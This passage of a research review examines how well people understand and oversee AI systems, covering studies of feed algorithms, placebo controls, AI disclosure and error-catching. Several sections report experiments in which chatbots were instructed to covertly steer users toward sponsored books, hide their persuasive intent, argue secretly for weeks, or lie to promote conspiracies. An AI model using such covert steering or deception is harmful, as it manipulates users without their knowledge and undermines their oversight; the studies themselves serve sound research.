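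An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind. Ranking by likes is available because every post displays a like count, but ranking by how long people linger on a post is not, because users never see that number. An algorithm is compact if a person can grasp its rule as one idea. Likes, views and retweets fit together as "engagement", but likes minus toxicity plus recency do not form a familiar idea. An algorithm is aligned if it applies the idea in the same way as the person does. A feed that puts the funniest posts first would not be aligned for someone with a different sense of humour. These criteria follow the stages of forming a mental model, in which people have to recognise what matters, combine it into a rule, and then apply the rule correctly.

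The researchers registered their hypothesis in advance and recruited 1,250 Americans online, about 50 for each algorithm. Every algorithm ranked political posts from Twitter/X. Participants first studied a feed of posts from the top and bottom of the ranking, without being told the rule. They then practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, learning each time whether they were right. A final round without feedback measured their accuracy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

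Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three criteria, and 54% of the time for the other twenty. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the others. In the statistical model, no single criterion or pair of criteria had a detectable effect, but meeting all three multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about six, beyond any separate or pairwise effects.

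Complexity did not decide the outcome, as a selection of the algorithms illustrates.

| What the feed put first | How it worked | Criterion it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Simple count | None |
| Most severely toxic posts | Deep-learning model | None |
| Best writing | Ratings by GPT-4o | None |
| Most first-person pronouns | Simple count | Available |
| Most commas relative to other punctuation | Simple ratio | Available |
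| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Short formula | Compact |
| Most likes, with random noise added | Count plus noise | Aligned |

A computer can easily count pronouns, but hardly anyone reading political posts thinks to look for them. Rating writing quality takes a large language model, yet participants did well at it because people's judgments of good writing are close enough to the model's ratings. Some of this success was indirect, since ranking by writing quality agreed with ranking by lack of toxicity on 85% of pairs. A participant who thought the feed favoured polite posts would also have done well.

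Participants had more trouble finding the rule than applying it. Those who described it completely were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described the rule fully or nearly so, and 125 of them had one of the five predictable feeds. The rest mostly relied on the numbers displayed on each post. Where likes, views and similar figures did not affect the ranking, 44% of participants still believed they did.

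A few people did well with the wrong theory. One put the shorter post first and scored 87%, although the real rule was the formula involving likes, retweets and views. Two others had nearly perfect scores because they marked down posts that were 15 to 17 days old, when the algorithm was counting pronouns. A theory that works by coincidence would stop working when the coincidence ended, and it would lead users to the wrong cause if they tried to work out why the feed had gone wrong.

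Many participants avoided being wrong by making their theories vaguer. More than 50 described adding factors when a practice question contradicted their first idea. One participant listed views, retweets, the date and whether a post was about Trump or Biden, but did not say how these combined. Almost any ranking fits a theory like that, so it is very hard to disprove.

The "if and only if" is stronger than this evidence can support. Popowski and colleagues themselves decided which algorithms met which criteria, although they acknowledge that all three criteria are matters of degree. Alignment also comes close to predictability by definition, since it means that a person with the right idea will reach the algorithm's answer. The finding that people rarely hit on the right idea is more informative.

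The experiment lasted one session and used a narrow range of posts and fixed rules that were the same for everyone, whereas real feeds change and adapt to each user. Real users have months to learn, but nobody tells them whether their predictions are right or shows them which posts ranked lowest. Popowski and colleagues expect many commercial feeds to do badly because they combine too many unrelated factors.

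Predicting a system is also different from overseeing it. A user who knows how a feed normally behaves will more easily notice an odd ranking. But people are best at predicting aligned algorithms, whose judgements match their own, and these are the ones they would least want to correct. Popowski and colleagues note that spotting errors often requires some knowledge of a system's inner workings, which their participants did not need to make predictions.

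### Controls that do nothing

Users need a way to act on their theories, but a control that appears to work can make a false theory more convincing. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) tested this in an interview study and an online study, using an experimental feed whose controls either worked or behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They often took responsibility for unexpected results, even when the controls were random. The paper also found that using the existing controls on real platforms made little difference to people's satisfaction, and that users often improvised, for example by scrolling quickly to reach what they wanted.

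In 2018, a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but the effect now looks much smaller. Hsu and colleagues, including Vaccaro, had 762 people from a random sample of American households browse a Twitter feed for one minute. Some had a working "popularity" slider, some had a fake one that shuffled the posts, and others had no slider. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 of a point.

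Part of the reason is that fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and slightly increased satisfaction as a result. The researchers also tried a button that only swapped the first two threads, and a shuffled feed with no controls. Neither made people noticeably happier, so the small effect probably came from what people expected the slider to do, not from the pleasure of clicking or seeing unfamiliar posts. The 2018 feed had shown ten posts at a time, so even a fake slider gave people more to read, which may explain much of the earlier result.

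Hsu and colleagues did not test whether people blamed themselves. Self-blame matters more for oversight than a fraction of a point in satisfaction, because someone who thinks they set a slider badly has no reason to report that it is broken.

People can also misunderstand a control that has a real effect. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier research in which some Facebook users believed that opting out of personalised advertising also stopped the company from tracking them online. Facebook also offered a setting that appeared to limit data sharing to "Friends Only", so users who chose it had good reason to think that only their friends would receive their data. But Facebook still passed the data to outside apps that those friends used, and a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

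### Working knowledge or guesswork

Researchers disagree about whether folk theories amount to algorithmic literacy. DeVito defines literacy largely as the ability to turn an awareness of algorithmic systems, and of how they affect one's goals, into a strategy. On this view, folk theories are a good basis for teaching because people already have them and can improve them as platforms change, whereas a fixed checklist of skills soon goes out of date.

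A false theory can also be useful. Quartz describes a 1986 study of home thermostats by Willett Kempton. Some people correctly saw the thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Others saw it as a tap that lets more heat flow the further they turn it. In some cases the second group used less energy.

Groups can also use folk theories. Perry and Ammari cite research on Chinese social media users who developed shared theories of what makes posts visible and used them to promote content together, although rival theories within the groups weakened the effort. In DeVito's imagined case, a theory protects a user from her family for a month, and she could not have waited for Facebook to publish its methods.

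Popowski and colleagues are more sceptical. They agree that a correct but incomplete theory can guide a user well enough, but they worry that people who hold several fragments may never put them together and test the result, and so become too confident in wrong ideas. Feeling in control is weak evidence that a user has avoided this problem. Eslami and colleagues found that learning about Facebook's algorithm made participants feel more in control on the site, but the placebo studies show that such feelings can arise, at least to a small degree, when a control does nothing.

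The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. A user deciding whether to leave a platform may only need to believe that it shows people whatever suits the company. Drivers can stay safe by knowing where their car tends to fail, even if they are wrong about why. But to correct a particular fault, a user has to identify its cause, and the evidence for folk theories is weakest for this task. More practice may not solve the problem. Popowski's participants found out immediately whether each practice prediction was right, but they still did little better than guessing with most of the algorithms.

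Access to a system's records might help more, though people would have to know the records exist. Of the 16 drivers Perry and Ammari interviewed, only one shared her car's data logs with them. She lived in California, where privacy rules gave her the right to request the logs, while the other Tesla owners could not get theirs. She had never looked at her logs before the researchers asked.

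## How hidden AI affects reliance and persuasion

Wrong beliefs about a system do the most damage when people act on them. A customer may decide whether to buy while mistaking a sales bot for a person, or a chatbot's sales pitch for neutral advice. To test whether the mistake changes the decision, researchers usually have everyone interact with the same software and vary only what people know about it.

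### Taking a machine for a person

Psychologists call the tendency to give advice less weight because an algorithm produced it algorithm aversion, and the tendency to give it more weight algorithm appreciation. If customers are averse, a company gains by passing its software off as human.

Early experiments found strong aversion to bots that disclosed what they were. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each has a reason to exploit the other. Some people played against a bot. According to Speech Technology's *The Dilemma of AI Transparency*, the bot started with a strategy that relied on its partner cooperating and changed it if the partner kept defecting. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's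 *Human-Machine Interactions* reports that bots won more cooperation when they posed as humans, and that cooperation fell once they revealed they were bots. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compared this to a help desk, where a caller who distrusts the bot may wait for a person even though the bot could have solved the problem sooner.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) tested how disclosing that a caller is a bot affects real purchases. More than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Bots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of an inexperienced worker. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were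 much shorter. They thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to prejudice and suggest that companies can reduce them by disclosing the bot later in the conversation. But customers may simply not want a machine to sell them things, however competent it is, and refusing lets them act on that preference. Late disclosure probably protects sales partly by leaving customers less time in the call to refuse.

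Both experiments are dated. In 2019 few people had used a chatbot that could hold a real conversation, and Luo and colleagues found a weaker effect among customers with previous experience of AI. Later experiments have mostly tested persuasion rather than sales, and they do not show the same general aversion.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues had people discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025). Their belief in it fell by about the same amount whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), conversations with a chatbot also weakened belief in health conspiracies. The researchers had expected the AI label to contribute, but concluded that belief fell despite the label.

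Other work has found that people are easier to persuade when they think they are talking to AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Everyone talked to a language model instructed to argue against their initial position, but some believed it was another participant. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued less, and changed their minds more as a result. In pilot studies, many people had said that AI can't hold a real opinion or that its opinion is fixed, so they saw little point in trying to convince it.

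Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports a similar pattern in politics. People were more receptive to an opposing message, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side when they believed the message came from AI. If this holds more widely, telling users that a chatbot is AI could make them less likely to resist it when it is wrong.

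People's opinion of an adviser does not reliably show how much they rely on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human adviser, but their donations did not differ.

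| Study | What people did | Effect of believing the partner was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Played a cooperation game | Less cooperation |
| Luo and colleagues | Took a sales call | Over 79.7% fewer purchases |
| Boissin and colleagues | Discussed a conspiracy theory | About equal persuasion |
| *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* | Discussed a health conspiracy theory | Label did not help |
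| Tomaino | Discussed a matter of opinion | More persuasion |

One possible explanation is that people care more about who is speaking when they want something human, such as fair play or sympathy, than when they receive arguments they can judge for themselves. But the cooperation and sales experiments are also the oldest, so the difference may be due to people getting used to AI. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 sales experiment with current chatbots and customers to find out.

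### A chatbot with a sponsor

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how strong covert influence can be. Its 2,012 participants, all frequent e-book readers, chose from 5,495 titles using either a search page or one of five leading language models. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

For two of the five groups, the only promotion was listing sponsored books first. One of these groups used a search page, and the other used a chatbot that described every book neutrally. For the remaining three groups, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to pick sponsored books. One of these three groups received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted title. For another, the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent.

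| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
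| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

The detection score measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change what people chose. When the operator instructed the chatbot to persuade, the share of people who picked a sponsored book more than doubled, with similar results across all five models. The danger therefore came from the operator's instructions, which users could not see, rather than from the conversational format.

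The chatbot described nearly all sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language, but its success was more closely associated with how it treated the other books. It added caveats and warnings to them, or described them so flatly that there seemed no reason to read them. Outright false claims were rare. The models chose their own tactics during each conversation, so these associations do not prove which tactics worked. They do help explain why so few people noticed anything, because a lukewarm description of an unfamiliar book looks like an honest opinion, and a user cannot see how the same chatbot would have described it without a sponsor.

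The warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Labels could still be useful, because the margin of error includes a reduction of about 12 points and the labelled group took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one. Labels also doubled the detection score, but most people still chose a promoted book. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label without applying it to the chatbot's advice. The label identified a sponsored book, but it did not show that the chatbot's praise for that book and doubts about its rivals were part of the same promotion. Occasionally the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

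Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the openly enthusiastic one raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points and the discreet one by 14, an effect about 60% smaller. The detection score also fell by about half. The discreet chatbot was less persuasive partly because it tailored its pitch less to the individual and described the other books more fully.

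It is less clear whether the steering harmed anyone. The software chose sponsored books at random, so they were probably as good as the rest. Participants could exchange their book for a $1 bonus, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between groups. Choosing a book one is happy with is not an error in the way that missing a diagnosis is, so showing over-reliance requires other evidence, such as experiments in which physicians receive wrong advice.

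The researchers then revealed the sponsorship and let participants decide again. In the three persuasion groups, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. The share also fell significantly in the neutral chatbot group, where the promotion had barely affected anyone's choice. Some people were therefore reacting to learning that the chatbot had a hidden purpose, regardless of whether it had influenced them.

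The labelled group's drop was as large as the other persuasion groups', although its members had known about the sponsorship from the start. They apparently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the warning and labels. The experiment covered only one session and one cheap product. A bad recommendation for an expensive product, such as a loan, would be harder to dismiss.

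### Suggestions and summaries

Writing assistants suggest words in the middle of a user's sentence without being asked, whereas a shopper asks a chatbot for a recommendation. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) tested whether such suggestions could change opinions. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants wrote about social issues, some of them with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side.

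In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view". The auto-complete tool continued that it should be, because the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Other essays covered standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Afterwards, participants rated their position on a five-point scale.

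People with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people without it, or about an eighth of the scale's full range. Most didn't recognise the bias or its influence on them, and roughly three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warnings about the bias did not reduce the shift, whether people saw them before or after writing.

The preprint of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* attributed part of the shift in attitudes to people building the biased views into their own text. Live suggestions moved people more than similar material shown as static text. But Science News reports that attitudes also shifted among participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Someone who rejects every suggestion would probably feel that they had resisted the tool, but they still have to read each one and may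 begin the next sentence with its argument in mind.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This at least gives him something to compare the suggestions with. The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they do not show how long the shift lasts.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a related gap between how much people were influenced and how much they thought they were. They studied the AI summaries of customer reviews that Amazon displays on its product pages, rewriting real summaries to make them clearly positive or negative. The 278 participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, again after seeing either the AI summary or four customer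 reviews, and a third time after seeing the other.

People's ratings of how they felt about a product moved an average of 0.64 points in the summary's direction, but the order in which they read the summary and the customer reviews made a large difference. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a negative summary moved ratings about 1.5 points when it came before the reviews and 0.6 when it came after. A positive summary moved them about 0.3 points when it came before and 0.2 when it came after. The reviews had a similar influence whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

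Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary although the summary had moved their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5% of cases. This comparison was not part of the original plan, and a low rank does not mean that people found the summary useless. A summary can also influence a rating without seeming helpful, for example by creating a bad first impression. Still, the pattern suggests that people who say they discount AI summaries may be influenced by them more than they realise.

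A campaign to make users more sceptical of AI would not help much here, because these users were already sceptical. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Reading the reviews did help, but shopping sites often put the AI summary first, and people who stop there never see the reviews. Real summaries are usually more measured than the ones in the experiment, so they may influence people less.

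### When warnings weaken the effect

A general warning often does not make AI less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Telling some of them that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by about 9 points. The only change that greatly reduced persuasion was instructing the chatbot not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

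More specific information can work better. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling participants in a short message that the model was biased against their political party reduced persuasion by 28%. Those who saw the message argued back more and were less receptive. The purpose disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was similarly specific and also worked. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection from a brief intervention.

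The difference may arise partly because a specific message gives people something to look for in what the chatbot writes. The kind of tool may also matter, since people can argue with a chatbot once they suspect it, whereas an autocomplete suggestion influences their thinking before there is anything to dispute.

Resistance is not always an improvement, however. The message about ChatGPT's bias helped participants resist the correction of a false belief. Good oversight would mean rejecting bad arguments and accepting good ones, and a warning that lowers trust in both cannot help users do this.

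People cannot reliably use their trust in a chatbot to judge whether it is misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with an AI model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It substantially raised belief when arguing for the theory and substantially lowered it when arguing against. People who heard the case for the theory found the model more informative and collaborative, and came away with more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against.

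Later corrections reversed the damage, so users could recover without detecting the deception themselves. But someone has to know that a correction is needed and reach the people concerned. The researchers could do this because they had instructed the model and knew who had talked to it. Telling the model to give only accurate information also sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards act on the system before any user has to notice a problem.

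### Why eight weeks of hidden argument did so little

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could secretly change people's politics over time, as the experiments with books and autocomplete might suggest. They split 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

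Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the underlying attitude scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), so the open conversation had about eleven times the effect.

Opportunity probably accounts for much of this gap. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. In simplified form:

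average effect = (share of people who receive the message) × (effect on those who receive it)

In most persuasion experiments the first factor is close to 1, because researchers assign people to the conversation. In the eight-week study, people who never brought up the policy never received the argument. If a covert argument were as persuasive as the open conversation, it would need to reach about 9% of users to produce an average shift of 0.034. If concealment removed 60% of its persuasive effect, as it did in the bookshop, it would need to reach about 24%. Both percentages are illustrative, because books and economic policy are very different subjects and an argument can arrive in small pieces over many weeks.

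Concealment also limits how persuasive a chatbot can be. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations, largely because it produced more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A chatbot that rapidly sent many arguments about economic policy in a casual exchange would reveal that it was AI, so a covert one must give up much of this advantage.

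A third difference is what people believed beforehand. Most readers in the bookshop had no settled opinion about unfamiliar titles, while the covert political chatbot argued against a view each person already held. Williams-Ceci's participants also wrote about contested issues, but they focused on one issue while the suggestions appeared and then gave their opinion.

The fading of persuasive effects may also have played a part. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. Covert arguments from the first weeks of the long experiment had time to lose some of their effect, whereas the open conversation came at the end.

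A model's influence also depends on whether it has been told to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's views when explicitly instructed to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only provided information, with whatever political lean they had by default. This fits the bookshop, where the neutral chatbot showed sponsored books first and still hardly influenced anyone.

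Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI is highly persuasive in studies but that this has not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve than laboratory results imply. But the lack of visible cases is weaker evidence against covert influence than against open campaigning, because few people will report a discreet chatbot if fewer than one in ten can identify what it is promoting.

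A small average shift can matter if enough people are exposed. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election, and a one-point change among two million voters would equal that number. The comparison is rough because changing someone's opinion on a policy is not the same as changing their vote. The experimental chatbot also argued against whatever view each person held, so its effects on the two sides would partly cancel out.

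The reassuring result applies less well to shopping. People seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but someone who asks which book to buy has already raised the subject on which a sponsor wants to influence them. Every such conversation is an opportunity to steer the customer, who may have no existing preference. The same is true of a review summary at the top of a product page. Covert influence is therefore likely to be strongest when users ask for help with a choice that the operator secretly wants to influence, and a company that sells recommendations can arrange for this to happen.

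The size of an effect does not by itself show how well people oversee a system. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. The participants who moved 21 points were openly presented with an argument. Some may have been wrong to accept it, but they could examine it, disagree, look for other evidence or end the conversation. People in the covert group moved far less, but if they did not recognise the chatbot's aim, they had no particular reason to do any of these things.

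## Whether knowing about the AI helps people catch its errors

Knowing that AI produced a diagnosis, an argument or a piece of code gives people an extra reason to check it. The worked example in the first section included the assumption that this makes them slightly more likely to notice a fault, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

### The same answer from a different source

As in the persuasion experiments, researchers keep the material the same and vary only its stated source. Real AI and human answers differ in quality and contain different mistakes, so comparing how people treat them would not settle the question. If researchers plant errors in the material and one group catches more of them, the stated source must be responsible.

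The choice of comparison group matters. People told nothing about the source are in the same position as most users of hidden AI, while people told that a human wrote the material are more like the Cursor customers who thought "Sam" was an employee.

Catching an error also takes several steps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advisers, separates scepticism, verification and reliance. Here, suspicion means thinking that an output may be wrong, checking means comparing it with something else, and correction means rejecting or repairing it if it is wrong. A person can suspect an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured suspicion or checking directly.

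### Wrong advice about chest X-rays

Physicians should be better able than most users to overrule bad advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients. Each case came with a chest X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but some participants read that they came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that they came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that their source performed on par with experts.

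Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, when they thought it came from AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. Yet the radiologists' diagnoses were about 40 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the stated source made no significant difference. The other physicians' accuracy dropped by about 38 points, again regardless of source.

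| Response to the two wrong suggestions | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected one | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Radiologists therefore rejected about half of the wrong suggestions, and the other physicians rejected 38%. These rates overstate how often they corrected the error, because any rejection of a wrong diagnosis counted as a success, whatever the physician proposed instead.

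The order of events may explain part of the result. Physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, but here they saw a diagnosis from the start and may have looked for signs that fitted it. They were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so some probably had doubts they did not act on.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of labels than about the effect of bad advice. The researchers described the AI as equal to an expert, which gave physicians little reason to check its advice more carefully than Dr. Johnson's. Each radiologist also saw only two wrong suggestions, which leaves roughly 138 judgements for each stated source. With so few, the experiment could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Physicians may also have been less careful than usual because they were completing a short online survey with no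 patient at risk.

The radiologists' suspicion also did not reappear in a similar experiment that used only correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), radiologists rated the two sources about equally. They were more confident in their diagnoses when they thought the advice came from AI, and participants as a whole were somewhat more accurate. Because all the advice was correct, greater accuracy only means that participants accepted the advice more often. The same readiness to agree could have made them less accurate if the AI had been wrong.

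Medical AI and physicians' experience of it have changed a great deal since these experiments. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies from a search that ran to May 2025. Thirteen analysed correct and incorrect AI advice separately, and these often found that incorrect advice made diagnoses worse. Two studies, including the 2021 experiment, found that experts resisted bad advice better than non-experts did.

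The review is less clear about the effect of the stated source. In two studies, clinicians who were wary of AI accepted advice more often when they thought it came from a person. This differs from the 2021 result, but accepting less AI advice improves care only if clinicians mainly reject bad advice. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, and only two took place in real clinics, so there is still little evidence on whether distrust of AI leads to better diagnoses.

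### A human label on a bad argument

Neither X-ray experiment included people who knew nothing about the source. *Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) did include such a group. In that study, 505 American adults rated the logic of 32 reader comments on news stories, on a scale from 1 ("not at all" accurate) to 5 ("completely"). Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. In one, the writer argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition.

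Humans had written all the comments with AI assistance. Each participant saw one description of the source throughout, or none.

| Stated source | Sound comments | Comments with a fallacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |

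The label hardly affected ratings of sound comments. But participants found bad arguments much more convincing when they thought a human had written them, and they were just as confident in their judgements. Those who read either of the two "human" descriptions finished about three minutes sooner on average than everyone else, which suggests they read less carefully.

People who saw an AI label judged the fallacies no more strictly than people who saw no label. The two groups' ratings differed by only 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the unlabelled group was, if anything, slightly stricter. The results suggest that falsely presenting AI output as human does more harm than leaving it unlabelled. A company in Cursor's position might therefore gain more by dropping the human name than by adding an AI label, although customer service answers differ from arguments in news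 comments.

This also complicates the formula in the first section, which gives all unaware users the same chance, *q*₀, of getting a fault corrected. Users who believe a person wrote something may be less likely to notice a fault in it than users who have not thought about the source.

People often assume human authorship without being told, which makes the fallacy experiment harder to interpret. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants labelled AI-altered posts "human" about as often as "AI", and human-written posts "human" three times as often as "AI". If the unlabelled readers in the fallacy experiment also assumed a human author, that assumption did not make them lenient, so the explicit words "written by human" must have had an effect of their own. If they suspected AI instead, they were already partly aware, and the experiment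 is weaker evidence about users who have no such suspicion.

Participants had also just read an introduction to logical fallacies, and half of what they saw was faulty. People scrolling through comments at home are unlikely to look as hard for mistakes, whether or not the comments are labeled.

The label "human with AI assistance" discloses that AI was involved, but readers were as lenient as when the label mentioned only a human. They took it to mean that a person had the ideas and AI polished the wording. Readers might make the same assumption about a letter that describes an official's decision as "supported by AI", even if the official only signed it.

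Labeling a text as human-written can also discourage people from changing it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 297 people with a background in computer science edited research paper abstracts and could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their version. Some abstracts were the published originals and others came from GPT-4o, and only some editors were told which kind they had.

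| Abstract | Average edit, source not stated | Average edit, source stated |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310 characters | 248 characters |
| AI-generated | 245 characters | 210 characters |

Editors changed human-written abstracts less when they knew a human had written them, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 22. They also edited AI-generated abstracts less on average when they knew about the AI, though that difference was not statistically significant. This result does not support the paper's conclusion that disclosure led to more extensive edits of AI text.

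The amount of editing is only a rough measure of how carefully people checked, since the researchers had not planted errors and a careful reader may decide that little needs changing. Reviewers, who did not know the source, accepted 77.3% of the edited AI abstracts when the editor knew about the AI and 70.6% when the editor did not. This difference was not statistically significant, but if it is real, knowing the source may have led to better edits without leading to more of them.

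Editors' descriptions of their habits did not match these results. One of the six editors interviewed after the experiment said, "I still double check anything from AI."

### Suspicion, checking and correction

Knowing that AI is involved often does not make people suspicious. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave 99 Polish students one of three GPT-4-generated dialogues about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, and the other two contained pseudoscience. The most extreme version included the claim that exercise releases "stress toxins" from the muscles. Students who recognised that AI was involved rated the information's credibility at 4.11 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.18 among those who thought two humans were talking.

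This comparison shows only a correlation, because the students formed their own beliefs about the source. It also combines accurate and false dialogues, so the average would not show whether students who recognised the AI trusted the accurate version more and the false ones less.

Familiarity with AI may make labels less effective. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The engineers were told whether each piece's author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. Disclosing AI use changed neither their ratings of the code nor the number of comments they left. But they rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when told that a senior engineer had written it.

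Almost 98% of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, so learning that a colleague had done so gave them little reason for extra caution. Butler and colleagues present the result as good news because earlier research had found that people who disclosed AI use received lower ratings. But users who have stopped judging AI-assisted work more harshly may also have stopped giving it extra scrutiny. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because it counted the engineers' comments rather than the bugs they found. The researchers also did not check that everyone had noticed the disclosure.

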